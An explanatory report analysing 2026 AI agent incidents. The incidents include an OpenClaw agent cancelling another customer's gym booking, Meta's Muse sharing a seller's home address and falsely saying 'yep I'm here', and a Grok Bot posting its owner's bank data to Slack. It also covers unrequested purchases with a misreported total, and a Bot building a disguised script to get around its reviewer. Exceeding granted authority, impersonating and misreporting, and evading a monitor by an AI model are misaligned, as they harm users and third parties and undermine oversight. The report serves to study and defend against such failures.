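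The public evidence comes almost entirely from Andrew and the agent's messages to him. He declined a BBC interview and deleted his blog post about the incident without explaining why. The agent's statement that the cancellation went through is weak evidence by itself, because agents sometimes misreport what they have done.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) issued a statement the day after ABC's report. ASD (2026) attributes the facts to ABC and mentions no investigation of its own, so the statement does little to confirm them independently. ASD classes the behaviour as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves a goal as worded by a route the user didn't intend. The cancellation fits this definition well, although the agent didn't fully achieve the goal because Andrew only reached third place.

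### Who is legally responsible

It is unclear who is liable under Australian law. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, told ABC that software can't be liable because it isn't a legal person. The Next Web lists four other candidates: the user, OpenClaw's developers, the company behind the model and the gym.

A criminal case against Andrew would depend on what he knew. The Parliament of Australia's *Hackers, Fraudsters and Botnets* describes a federal offence of "knowingly and intentionally" accessing or changing restricted data without authority. In Victoria, where Andrew lives, prosecutors must also prove intent, according to Criminal Solicitors Melbourne's *Have you been charged with Unauthorised Access*. Andrew says he learned of the cancellation only afterwards and never meant to take anyone's place. The early bookings are harder to judge if he kept them after learning how the agent had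 made them. Lawyers could also dispute whether data counts as restricted when the system failed to protect it.

Civil liability doesn't always require intent. Mallesons' *Agentic AI*, guidance from an Australian law firm in early 2026, says that a person or company is generally not liable for a human agent who exceeds their authority. It warns against relying on this for AI agents, which the law treats as IT systems. Mallesons knew of no Australian case on the question and advised organisations to assume they are liable for what their agents do. This advice is for businesses, and a court might treat a private gym member differently. Thomson Geer, another Australian law firm, also considers it unsettled how far existing doctrines apply to AI agents.

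### Why account permissions would not have protected the gym's customer

Read-only access would have prevented the deletions in Yue's inbox because Google enforces it. The gym's booking system accepted the cancellation of another customer's place, although Andrew's membership presumably gave him no right to cancel it. A read-only login might not have prevented this, even if the gym had offered one, because the same faulty system would have had to enforce it.

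The other controls wouldn't have done much better. The booking system had no bin from which the agent could restore the place, and a rate limit wouldn't have stopped the single cancellation that did the harm. A stop button wouldn't have helped Andrew, who learned about the cancellation after it had happened.

A gate on Andrew's own computer could have worked, for example by allowing the agent to book one class within the normal period and blocking every other change on the gym's site. But someone would have had to write that rule for this gym. ceLLMate relies on websites to publish descriptions of their own actions, and a gym that doesn't check who is cancelling a booking is unlikely to do that.

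ASD recommends that people review and approve an agent's actions, especially those that may affect other users. Approval would have helped here if the request had shown whose place the agent was about to cancel. If it had shown only a booking number, Andrew could easily have thought the booking was his.

Better training might also have led the model to report the weakness without testing it on a real customer. The agent's apology suggests that it missed the main problem. It apologized for not using a "dry-run approach", meaning a simulated cancellation, but according to The Next Web it did not apologize for trying to take someone's place.

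The gym could reliably fix the fault by checking that customers change only their own bookings, but this would protect only the gym's customers. ASD also advises people to use agents only for low-risk tasks. Most agent owners would have considered booking a gym class low-risk, because they can't tell from the outside whether a booking system is secure.

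## Meta's Muse: a home address given to a buyer

Meta launched its consumer agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026, with several protections that the two OpenClaw owners did not have. Later that month, a Muse agent gave its owner's home address to a stranger and said that the owner was there. No attacker was involved, and the agent wrote from an account its owner had asked it to use.

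### Muse's design

Muse is meant for people with no technical knowledge. Its owner writes to it in an app or on WhatsApp, and it can send mail, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes three main protections:

- Each owner's Muse runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud, which other people's agents cannot reach.
- A separate agent called Sentinel runs on the same machine, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it.
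- Muse checks with its owner before sensitive actions "like sending an email or making a purchase".

Owners also choose what Muse may do in each connected app, for example whether it can only read their mail or also send it. Muse can use stored passwords and payment cards without seeing them. Owners can inspect a record of everything it has done and plans to do.

Sheasha (2026), a vice president at Meta's AI lab, explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that the virtual machine has two isolated parts. One, the runtime cell, holds Muse's harness, its files and the programs it runs. Even a program with full control of the cell has no special rights outside it. The other holds the security services, including models and classifiers that inspect the input and output of Muse's own model, partly to detect prompt injection. Meta's engineers assumed that the agent might be under attack and tried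 to limit the damage. Sheasha also warns that Muse "can and will still make mistakes".

Sentinel can allow an action, block it or refer it to the owner, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) reports that Sentinel first checks for an existing policy that authorises the action and refers the action to the owner only if there is none. In that respect it works like a permission gate, although Meta calls it an agent.

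Some of these policies are standing permissions, which an owner gives once to cover later actions of the same kind. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action start approving without thinking. Muse therefore goes ahead with lower-risk tasks that its owner has already authorised. An owner can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period.

### The keyboard sale

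Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, wanted to sell a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. He let Muse handle his listings as an experiment, which lasted one day according to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*. The Guardian interviewed Robb and the buyer, and Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarises the Guardian's report. The Guardian also reviewed messages from the exchange, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies*. These interviews and messages are better evidence than exists for the gym booking.

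Robb set up the sale on 24 September. The rest happened on a Saturday, presumably the 26th:

1. A buyer named Usman asked whether the keyboard was still available. Muse replied immediately, from Robb's account, that it was.
2. Muse and Usman agreed on a price, which Robb later called a lowball. Usman asked for the address, and Muse sent it.
3. Several hours later, Usman arrived at Robb's apartment building with his wife and daughter and wrote that he was there. Muse replied, "yep I'm here!" Robb was out.
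4. Nobody came to the door, and Usman left after about 20 minutes.
5. An hour later, Muse sent Usman an apology, written as if by Robb, for having "got tied up".

Robb knew nothing about this until Muse told him afterwards, according to *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026). His own first message to Usman came about a day later. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the two eventually made amends.

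### What Robb had authorised

Robb says he gave Muse his address so it would know the pickup location, but never agreed to share it with buyers. He also says Muse accepted low offers without asking him.

David Singleton, Meta's vice president of engineering for consumer products at the same lab, replied publicly that Meta wanted to find out what had happened. He added that in every similar report Meta had looked into, Muse "was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, describes Meta's position as being that Muse usually asks. Sood pointed out at the time that Singleton's reply did not explain Robb's case, and that Muse might have exceeded its permissions or acted within them.

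After speaking with Singleton, Robb reported that when he asked Muse to handle his Marketplace messages, it had offered him two choices, "Allow One Time" and "Allow Always". He chose the second, "thinking it would still send approvals to accept offers later down the line". According to Bot Mutiny, this let Muse answer all his later Marketplace messages with the information he had provided, including his address. Robb says Meta told him it would make the choice clearer.

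Robb had entered the pickup location and separately approved automatic replies. Muse told him it had "incorrectly treated those two things as permission" to give buyers the address, and added, "I never asked for consent." This is weak evidence about what happened inside the model, because a model can produce a plausible but incorrect explanation for a mistake. But the two actions Muse listed match what Robb says he did.

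The accounts conflict less than they seem to. Muse asked Robb for permission to reply to messages, but not whether it could give a particular buyer his address. The wording of the permission request seems more at fault than Robb, because someone who allows automatic replies has little reason to expect them to include inviting strangers to their home.

Another owner besides Robb has disputed what Muse was allowed to do. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users — but not in a good way* mentions a technology columnist whose private messages Muse reportedly read without explicit permission.

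### Why the protections did not stop the message

The virtual machine probably worked as intended. Robb had given Muse the address himself, and Marketplace was the service he wanted it to use. A login check like the one Anthropic added to Cowork would have found nothing wrong either, because the message came from Robb's own account.

If Meta's description is accurate, Sentinel must have approved the message, since nothing leaves the machine without its approval. Most likely, "Allow Always" created a policy that covered Marketplace replies, so Sentinel approved the reply containing the address without prompting Robb. This inference fits both SiliconANGLE's description of Sentinel and Robb's account of his choice, but neither confirms it for this message.

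A monitor that checked the text of each reply might not have done better. A second model is most useful when something looks out of place, such as a price tracker publishing API keys. A street address in a message to a buyer looks ordinary, because almost every local pickup requires one. The same message would have been fine if Robb had accepted the offer and agreed on a time. To tell the two cases apart, the monitor would have needed information about what Robb had agreed to, which the message did not contain.

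Usman obtained the address by asking a normal question, so Meta's classifiers for prompt injection had nothing to detect. Meta offers researchers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user, but this disclosure did not involve one.

The message "Yep I'm here!" should have been easier to catch. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Muse knew where Robb was. A second model could have compared the statement with the information available to Muse and flagged it as unsupported. But Meta describes Sentinel's job as deciding whether an action is authorised, and a monitor can correctly decide that an agent is allowed to send a message without checking whether the message is true.

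The promised confirmation probably never appeared because the standing permission had replaced it. This is also an inference, though Robb's account of his conversation with Singleton supports it. Meta's examples of sensitive actions are emails and purchases, and a Marketplace reply is neither. If Muse skips confirmation only for lower-risk tasks, as Axios reports, Meta's software must have treated all Marketplace replies as lower-risk, whether Muse was confirming that a keyboard was available or giving a stranger Robb's home address.

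Meta's Agents Rule of Two would have required supervision here, because Muse was reading messages from strangers, had private data and could message outsiders. "Allow Always" removed Robb's supervision and left only Sentinel. The same three capabilities let Muse leak the address by mistake, without any prompt injection.

The other two protections did not cover this case. Muse's secure storage hides passwords and card numbers from the agent, but Muse could read the address like any other text. Muse's record of its actions may have been complete, but a record helps only if the owner checks it in time. Robb says he received no notice of the deal or the meeting. A notification when Muse sent the address would have given him several hours to cancel or arrange to be home.

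Afterwards, Robb told Muse to stop giving out his address and asked friends to test it. He told the Guardian that it "literally gave my address out to five people". The test was informal and the number of attempts is unknown, so it doesn't give a failure rate. It resembles what happened in Summer Yue's inbox, where Yue also relied on an instruction to the model. If the standing permission was still in force, Sentinel would have kept approving the replies whatever Robb had told Muse. Owners can change Muse's access at any time, and revoking the permission would have been more dependable than an instruction.

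### Harm to the buyer

Usman thought he was writing to Robb the whole time. He drove half an hour to collect the keyboard, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation, and left angry and without it. The reply that kept him waiting and the later apology were both false. Neither contained private information, so a filter that checked only for leaks of Robb's data would have let them through.

Usman had not agreed to deal with an agent, and he had no settings to change. The protections in Meta's announcement cover the owner's data, money and accounts. They do little for the people an agent writes to, even though Meta advertises that Muse can negotiate on its owner's behalf. The gym customer was in a similar position when an OpenClaw agent reportedly cancelled their place on the waiting list.

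The false reply could have had worse consequences. People who go to a stranger's home to buy something rely on the seller's messages to judge whether the visit is safe. Robb was also at risk, since an angry stranger now knew where he lived.

Robb had assumed that Muse's messages would carry a label, because Meta owns Marketplace, Messenger and Muse. "It's almost imitating me," he said. The Guardian noted that Meta AI, the company's chatbot, makes it obvious that people are talking to a machine.

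A label would not have stopped Muse from sending the address, but with one, Usman could have asked Robb himself for confirmation before driving over. A label also has a drawback for the owner, because a buyer who knows that an agent is replying may push harder for a low price or try to get it to reveal more. Labelling still seems better than leaving buyers mistaken about whom they are dealing with.

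### What a narrower permission would look like

Robb's standing permission covered everything Muse might write in one channel. A narrower one would specify who may receive the address, which data Muse may send and when, and how Robb finds out. These conditions overlap with those of contextual integrity, the theory that a disclosure should be judged by the norms of its setting.

| Condition | "Allow Always", as Robb describes it | A narrower permission |
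|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Anyone who writes about a listing | One buyer whose offer Robb has accepted |
| Item of data | Any information Robb provided for the sale | The pickup address only |
| Moment | Any time | After Robb confirms a pickup time, and only until the sale ends |
| Notice to the owner | None that Robb received | A notification as soon as Muse sends the address |

The recipient condition alone would have kept the address from Usman, because Robb had not accepted his offer. The notice would have reached Robb before Usman did, but it would not have prevented the disclosure.

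The moment matters because nobody can undo the disclosure once a buyer has read the address. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, made a similar point about agents when he told Sataua that an owner can withdraw an agent's access but that there is "no taking back" what it has already seen.

Muse's permission could be narrower without constantly interrupting Robb. Suppose 30 people ask about a keyboard and each conversation needs four replies. If Robb had to approve every reply, he would get 120 requests and would probably stop reading them, as the approval rates for Claude Code suggest. If Muse could answer routine questions freely but had to ask before accepting an offer and before sending the address, each serious buyer would require two approvals. Even if two buyers failed to turn up and a third bought the keyboard, Robb would approve only six actions.

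Such a permission is harder to enforce than to write, because software can recognise a full street address in a message but may miss a description such as "the building opposite the library". One solution would be to treat the address as Muse already treats passwords. Muse would write a placeholder, and software outside the runtime cell would insert the address once Robb approved. Muse could then arrange a pickup without having access to the address.

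This works only if Muse can't find the address elsewhere. An agent with access to its owner's mailbox can read the address on a delivery receipt. Veronica Rivera, a professor at Georgia Tech, told Sataua that using an agent is like handing someone keys and a to-do list, and that the risk depends on which keys. An owner who wants to keep an address private would do better to sell a keyboard through an agent with no mailbox access.

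According to Axios, Muse's permissions can already be limited to a single transaction, but Robb describes being offered only two choices, to approve one reply or all of them. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an option in between, which approves the current action and future low-risk ones through the same account, while higher-risk actions may still need confirmation. "Always allow" is not available for actions that require an additional safety review. A similar option in Muse might have given Robb the later approvals he expected. But Muse would have had to judge the risk of each message by its content, since a reply about availability and a reply with a home address go through the same app.

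In October 2026, Meta described safeguards in Muse Wonder, a newer family of models for agents. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta trained these models not to share private information without permission and designed them to check with users before important actions. Meta also recommends human confirmation before anything irreversible. Such training could prevent some disclosures like Robb's, but a model that treats "Allow Always" as permission to share the address would still send it.

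## Grok Bot: bank details posted in a company chat

A few days after the failed keyboard pickup, another AI agent disclosed its owner's private information. Shane Mac, a tech founder and investor, wrote on X that the agent had posted his personal bank balances under his name in his company's Slack, a workplace chat service. Nothing he wrote about it suggests an attack.

The agent was a Grok Bot. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok Bot with the coding company Cursor in August 2026. A user can create several agents, called Bots, and give each a job such as research or expenses. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) says Bots carry out whole jobs and "only come back when something needs your approval".

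### The financial audit in the executive channel

One of Mac's Bots reportedly had read-only access to his bank accounts, and another had access to the company's Slack. On a Thursday, presumably 1 October, a Bot posted what it called a monthly financial audit in the executive team's channel. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the post detailed Mac's spending, including card payments and septic drains for a home gym in a barn.

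Mac's screenshots show him confronting the Bot, which replied "That's on me" and said it would check the channel and delete the post if it was still there. Deletion limits how many more people see a balance, but it can't undo the disclosure to those who have already read it.

The two explanations of the leak give little detail. *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) links it to the Bots' shared cloud computer. *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (InternetUA, 2026), from a Ukrainian news site, says the agent confused the names of two chats. Both could be true. The shared computer would explain how a report on Mac's bank accounts could reach Slack at all, and the confused names would explain why it was posted in that channel.

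It is also unclear how Mac had connected his bank. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot adds team workspaces, Plaid finance tools, and voice calls* (2026), on 30 September Musk publicised a new Grok Bot feature that uses Plaid, a service that links bank accounts to other apps. That was probably the day before the leak, but the timing doesn't prove that Mac used the feature.

### One computer for all of a user's Bots

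Grok Bot has a strong sandbox. According to Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise*, each user's work runs in its own small virtual machine, so one customer's Bots can't reach another customer's files. But all of a user's Bots run inside the same boundary, and SpaceXAI's *Use the computer and apps* says they share files, browser logins and command-line credentials. Each Bot has its own screen, but the screens are not security boundaries.

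Connected apps are shared too, so a user who connects Slack for one Bot makes it available to all of them. If Mac's account worked as this page describes, every Bot he ran had access to both his bank and Slack, even if he had connected them for different Bots.

The report could therefore have reached Slack in several ways:

1. A Bot reads the bank data through a connected app or a logged-in browser.
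2. It writes a report. It can then post the report itself, save it where another Bot will find it, or hand it over in a message.
3. The Bot that posts the report uses the shared Slack connection, which writes as the user who connected it and can reach any channel where that user can post.
4. Slack receives a valid request from a member of the executive channel and publishes the message.

We don't know which of these paths the audit took. All of them stay within the permissions the user granted, so the virtual machine has nothing to block. SpaceXAI also keeps the login tokens for connected apps off the shared computer, which protects the tokens from theft but doesn't prevent this leak, because a Bot can use the Slack connection without having access to its token.

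SpaceXAI's *Frequently asked questions* warns, "Do not use separate Bots as a security boundary." The page dates from November, but VelvetShark's *Grok Bot after 67 real jobs* had quoted the same sentence by early September, about a month before Mac's leak.

Ancell's article says Mac should have read the fine print. That seems harsh, because Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot* tells users to create a separate Bot when work has its own set of tools or its own "approval boundary", and gives an Expense Manager as one example. Someone who follows that advice could easily assume that only the Expense Manager can use the bank connection.

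The blogger VelvetShark had a smaller accident of the same kind. A Bot that was supposed to read one post on X ran the write command instead and published something from the blogger's account. Another time, an Instagram post went live although its scheduled job was marked as interrupted, and the blogger could not tell which process had posted it. Shared logins make mistakes easier to make and also harder to trace, because every Bot acts under the same name.

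### Why read-only access did not help

A read-only bank connection lets software see an account but not move money out of it. If the bank or an intermediary enforces the limit, an agent can't get around it by misunderstanding its task. Mac's money was presumably safe throughout.

Mac's privacy depended on a different permission. To disclose a balance, an agent has to read it in one place and write it in another, in this case Slack. Read-only access would have protected Summer Yue's mail because the harm there was a change to the mailbox. In Mac's case, reading was the dangerous step, and the bank could not control what happened to the numbers afterwards.

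The lethal trifecta doesn't describe this case well either. Willison's test includes untrusted content because a thief needs some way to influence the agent, but an accidental leak requires only private data and a way to send it. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which addresses only prompt injection, would allow an agent to have both without supervision, provided it read no untrusted content.

The risk of a read-only connection depends on the agent's other connections. An agent that can read a bank account and do nothing else can report what it finds only to its owner. If it can also post to Slack, the same seemingly safe permission lets it embarrass him by showing his bank details to his executives.

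### Contextual integrity

The audit leaked Mac's bank data, even though the executive channel was not public and he had already shared the data with software run by another company. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which she set out in the 2004 article *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, describes this leak better than a distinction between private and public information does. In her account, privacy means that information flows in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness has not lost any privacy, but would if the doctor told the patient's employer.

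The theory describes a flow by five parameters. The table compares a spending report that only Mac sees with the one his colleagues saw.

| Parameter | Report to Mac alone | Report posted in Slack |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | A Bot working for Mac | A Bot writing as Mac |
| Recipient | Mac | The executive team |
| Subject | Mac | Mac |
| Type of information | Balances and spending | Balances and spending |
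| Terms of transmission | For his own use | Without his approval |

The subject and the type of information are the same in both columns. A filter that detects only bank balances can't distinguish the two flows, and blocking both would make a finance agent pointless.

If the balances had belonged to the company, a monthly financial report in the executive channel would have been ordinary business. This may be why the mistake was possible, though that is speculation, and it is certainly a reason why a second model checking the message might have approved it. To catch the mistake, the checker would have to notice that the drains were for Mac's barn. The Muse agent's message with a home address was hard to judge for a similar reason.

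*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta, Mitchell and Nissenbaum, 2006) expressed the theory in formal logic, with two kinds of norm. A positive norm permits a flow of information under some condition, and a negative norm forbids a flow unless some condition holds. A message is acceptable if at least one positive norm permits it and it violates no negative norm. App permissions mostly supply positive norms. For example, Mac may post in this channel, so software acting for him may too. Mac also needed a negative norm, for example that information about his personal accounts goes to nobody else unless he has approved the recipient.

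Somebody still has to write that norm, because the theory doesn't supply it. One founder might share personal finances with a co-founder before a funding round, while another would be horrified by the idea. An agent can learn general customs from its training, but it can't infer every private arrangement from them.

### How often agents disclose too much

Mac's case is a single incident, so it doesn't show how often agents disclose private information unprompted. Researchers have measured this in tests where nobody attacks the agent, and agents did poorly in the earlier tests.

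*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) expanded 493 privacy norms, written in terms of contextual integrity, into short stories and then into simulated records of an agent at work, with emails or notes it had already read. The model had to write the final action, such as a message to a colleague. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in 39%, even when instructed to protect privacy. The models did much better when asked whether a disclosure was acceptable. They didn't reliably apply that judgment during a task, much as the web agents Chen and colleagues tested followed injections that they could identify when asked.

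*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents that operate websites follow data minimisation, the principle that a system should use only the personal data its task requires. Its 246 tasks take place on working copies of a shop, a discussion forum and a site for software developers. The agent receives material, such as a conversation, that mixes information it needs with irrelevant private details, and has to complete the task without revealing those details. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude models all sometimes entered details that the task didn't need. Instructions that explained the principle reduced these leaks but didn't eliminate them.

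A third benchmark, *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), is closer to the situation of a Bot that remembers its owner for months. It gave models invented user profiles with more than 100 personal attributes each, then asked for messages in which only some attributes belonged. The worst model revealed up to 69% of the attributes in settings where they were inappropriate. GPT-5 did far better on any one task, but its violations accumulated, from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times. Telling the models to be careful about privacy made them share either everything or nothing.

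These models are old by late 2026, and current ones probably leak less per task. Accumulated leaks matter more for an agent that works every day, because its owner can't take back an early disclosure even if later messages are fine.

SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports newer evidence on a broader kind of mistake. In an October study from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of runs. Exceeding authority can also mean deleting a file or placing an order, so this figure is not a disclosure rate. Still, it suggests that better models have not yet made unrequested actions rare.

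### Separate machines and logins

The most direct remedy is to give the finance agent its own computer, memory and logins, with no connection to Slack. It could still make mistakes in its report, but only its owner would see them.

Sharing logins between Bots quickly multiplies access. Suppose a user has eight Bots and six connected services, and each Bot needs two of the services. Separate logins would create 16 pairings of a Bot with a service, whereas sharing creates 48. The user doesn't need the 32 extra pairings, and some of them combine private data with a way to publish it.

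Separate computers would not be enough if app connections still belonged to the whole account, as they do in Grok Bot. SpaceXAI says group messages and direct handoffs can also carry context between Bots, so a finance Bot without Slack could still pass its audit to a Bot with Slack. A separated system needs a rule for handoffs, such as requiring the owner's approval before anything leaves the finance agent.

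All this makes the product less convenient, and convenience is much of the reason people like it. VelvetShark typed a short request for a place to fix jewelry. One Bot expanded it into a full brief for another, with the right neighbourhood and a preference for owner-run shops. It could add these details because the shared computer held the blogger's notes, 3,990 files in all. A strictly separated research agent would have had to ask for them. VelvetShark says that OpenClaw can give each agent its own memory and logins, and describes this as "More setup, cleaner boundaries."

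A temporary computer is a partial alternative. Anthropic creates a new environment for each Cowork session and removes it when the session ends, so a bank report saved there can't appear in a later session unless someone has copied it elsewhere. However, the agent also loses whatever it had set up, and it could still post bank details to Slack if it can use both the bank and Slack in the same session.

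A simpler option is to separate access within a single service. *A deep dive into Grok Bot* (Copes, 2026) recommends giving Bots dedicated accounts with the smallest role they need. The Slack app can post only where its connected user can, so a Bot connected through a separate user who belonged only to a project channel could not have posted in the executive one. Slack would have blocked the message even if the Bot mistook one channel for another. Colleagues would also see that an agent had written the Bot's messages. However, the company would have to manage an extra account, and the Bot could no longer summarise the executives' discussions for Mac. Mac would also have to stay logged out of his own Slack account in the Bots' shared browser, or they could post from there.

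### Giving the agent less data

An agent can't repeat a number it never received. *Add financial insights to your agent*, from the payments company Stripe, describes a system in which an app requests separate permissions for balances, transactions and account details, which gives finer control than a single read-only switch. An agent that sorts last month's spending, for example, needs the transactions but not the balance.

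With that restriction, Mac's executives would not have learned how much money he had, but they would still have read about the septic drains, because a spending report is built from transactions. A stricter design would have ordinary software add up the spending by category and give the model only the totals. A total for "home improvement" would have been less embarrassing than an itemised list.

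The agent becomes less useful at each step. Without balances, it can't say whether its owner can afford a new boiler, and with only category totals, it can't spot a double charge from the gym. The totals may be enough for a monthly overview, but an agent used to find forgotten subscriptions needs the individual transactions and has to be denied access to Slack instead.

### Checking the recipient before sending

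The last chance to stop the audit was just before the Bot posted it to the channel. In *Approvals, security, and privacy*, SpaceXAI advises users to set explicit boundaries for sending messages and publishing content, and users can add rules that make a Bot ask first. Mac could have required approval for every Slack post. That would have worked if the request showed the channel and the text, and if he read it. But if the Bot posted 30 routine updates a day, he would soon stop reading the requests.

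Grok Bot also has Auto Review, a model that checks actions before they happen. It blocked about ten of VelvetShark's 67 jobs, and the blogger judged every block correct. In one case, a Bot was building a disguised script to get around the reviewer. But SpaceXAI says Auto Review doesn't cover every side effect and should be used alongside controls that don't depend on a model's judgment.

A reviewer also needs to check whether a destination is appropriate for the specific information being sent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar reviewer for a coding agent, intended partly to block private data from going to "untrusted destinations". A company's executive channel is a trusted destination by most definitions, but it was the wrong place for these bank details. A list of trusted destinations can't make that distinction because it doesn't specify which information each one should receive.

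Information-flow control could prevent a post like this. Software would label everything from the bank connection as readable only by Mac, and the label would follow the data into any report. Before a post, a permission gate would compare the label with the channel's members. The reader labels in SPIDES name whole sites, so a rule for Mac's case would have to name people or channels instead. The software would also have to track the label through summaries and handoffs between Bots, a step for which SOPGuard has to rely on the model.

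A blunter rule avoids that difficulty by preventing a session from posting anywhere except in the owner's own chat with the Bot once it has read bank data. Files and messages that the session passes to other Bots would have to carry the same restriction. This seems the best tradeoff for a finance agent, which rarely has a reason to write to anyone else. The drawback is that the owner would have to approve or personally handle exceptions, such as sending a total to an accountant.

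SpaceXAI already applies rules like this to email. A user can give the Bots their own email address, and SpaceXAI says they don't use it in Slack threads or in chats where someone else is talking to the Bot. An email written by a scheduled job stays a draft until the user presses Send. If Mac's monthly audit came from a scheduled job, the same rule for Slack would have left it as a draft. But the rule would also delay every harmless scheduled update until he sent it.

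## Unrequested purchases and the limits of confirmation prompts

Shopping agents usually ask the user to confirm just before payment, much as an email stays a draft until its owner presses Send. This step failed to prevent three unrequested orders in 2025 and 2026, none of which involved an attacker. In two cases the agent skipped the step. In the third, a person completed the checkout without noticing the agent's mistake.

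### Eggs, a swimsuit and more eggs

OpenAI released a preview of Operator, a browser agent, in early 2025. On 7 February, the date given by the AI Incident Database, it spent money belonging to Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist who was testing it. According to The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), Fowler wanted Operator to look for "the cheapest set of a dozen eggs" he could have delivered. He entered his address and logged the agent in to grocery delivery services.

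Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to Instacart, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app notified him of a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 and paid another $18.24 for delivery, fees and a tip, for a total of $31.43, but it reported a total of $19.68.

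OpenAI required Operator to ask before any purchase. It told Fowler that the agent had made a mistake and that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". It also promised to get better at detecting ambiguous situations "where the model should default to asking for user input". This wording suggests that the model decided when to ask. If so, Operator's confirmation step was more like Summer Yue's instruction to her OpenClaw agent than a permission gate.

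InternetUA described a similar case in October 2026. Annika Benning had returned a swimsuit and wanted help choosing a replacement. An AI agent placed an order, paid for it with the refund and skipped the usual confirmation. InternetUA covers the case in one sentence and names neither the agent nor the shop, so this is much weaker evidence than Fowler's first-hand account. The confirmation may have failed as it did in Operator, or the agent may have used a payment route that never triggered it.

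In November 2026, Matt Smith, who works at an investment firm, received 72 eggs after giving his agent a photo of a shopping list. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the agent's explanation from a screenshot Smith posted. The agent wrote that it had put four cartons of 18 eggs "in the cart you checked out". It suggested it had misread the line for eggs, but Smith pointed out that his list had no such line.

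If the agent's message is accurate, Smith placed the order himself, although Landymore's headline attributes it to the agent. Requiring human approval before payment would have changed nothing, because a person had already reviewed the cart, or at least had the chance to.

### How an agent can pay without a card

None of these agents needed a card number. Many shops store their customers' card details, so once a customer has logged in, placing an order takes one click and the shop charges the stored card. Fowler wrote that he hadn't thought about this when he logged Operator in to the grocery services. Muse's secure storage, which hides card numbers from the agent, would not help at a shop that already has the card on file.

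The stored card may be one its owner has forgotten. In *AI agents are coming, and one already tried to buy pavlova ingredients*, Fonseka describes a test in which Amanda Williamson of Deloitte in New Zealand asked an agent to order a pavlova. Within minutes, it had filled a cart with ingredients and tried to charge an old credit card of hers.

Purchases made with store credit are even easier to overlook. When a shop refunds a purchase as credit, it deducts later orders from that credit without involving a bank or card company. If Benning's refund was store credit, she would not have received the kind of card notification that alerted Fowler, and a limit on her card would not have applied.

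Comparing prices can also bring an agent within one click of placing an order. Shops often add delivery and service fees only at checkout, so an agent looking for the cheapest total has to fill a cart and open the final checkout page. Fowler's request practically required Operator to reach that page.

For a search like his, the simplest protection is a separate shop account with no saved card and no credit. The agent can see the fees but can't pay them. The owner has to place the order from their own account, a small inconvenience if they only wanted a recommendation.

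### How people respond to permission prompts

The best measurements of how often users approve permission prompts come from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them, compared with 93% in the company's earlier figures.

If 97 of 100 requests are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve 97 of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The relevant measure is how often people reject a dangerous request. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment and didn't know which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

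Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic approver, a model that reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

The automatic approver missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers rejected only six of them. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Adding human review to an automatic check may not catch what the check missed.

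The experiment probably makes people look somewhat worse than they are. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for its automatic approver. But the decline over a session is harder to explain this way, because the testers had just as little to lose at the start.

People who see too many prompts also switch them off, so a product designed to require confirmation for every action can end up with users who confirm almost nothing. In Claude Code, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Matt Robb made a similar choice when he gave Muse standing permission to answer his Marketplace messages.

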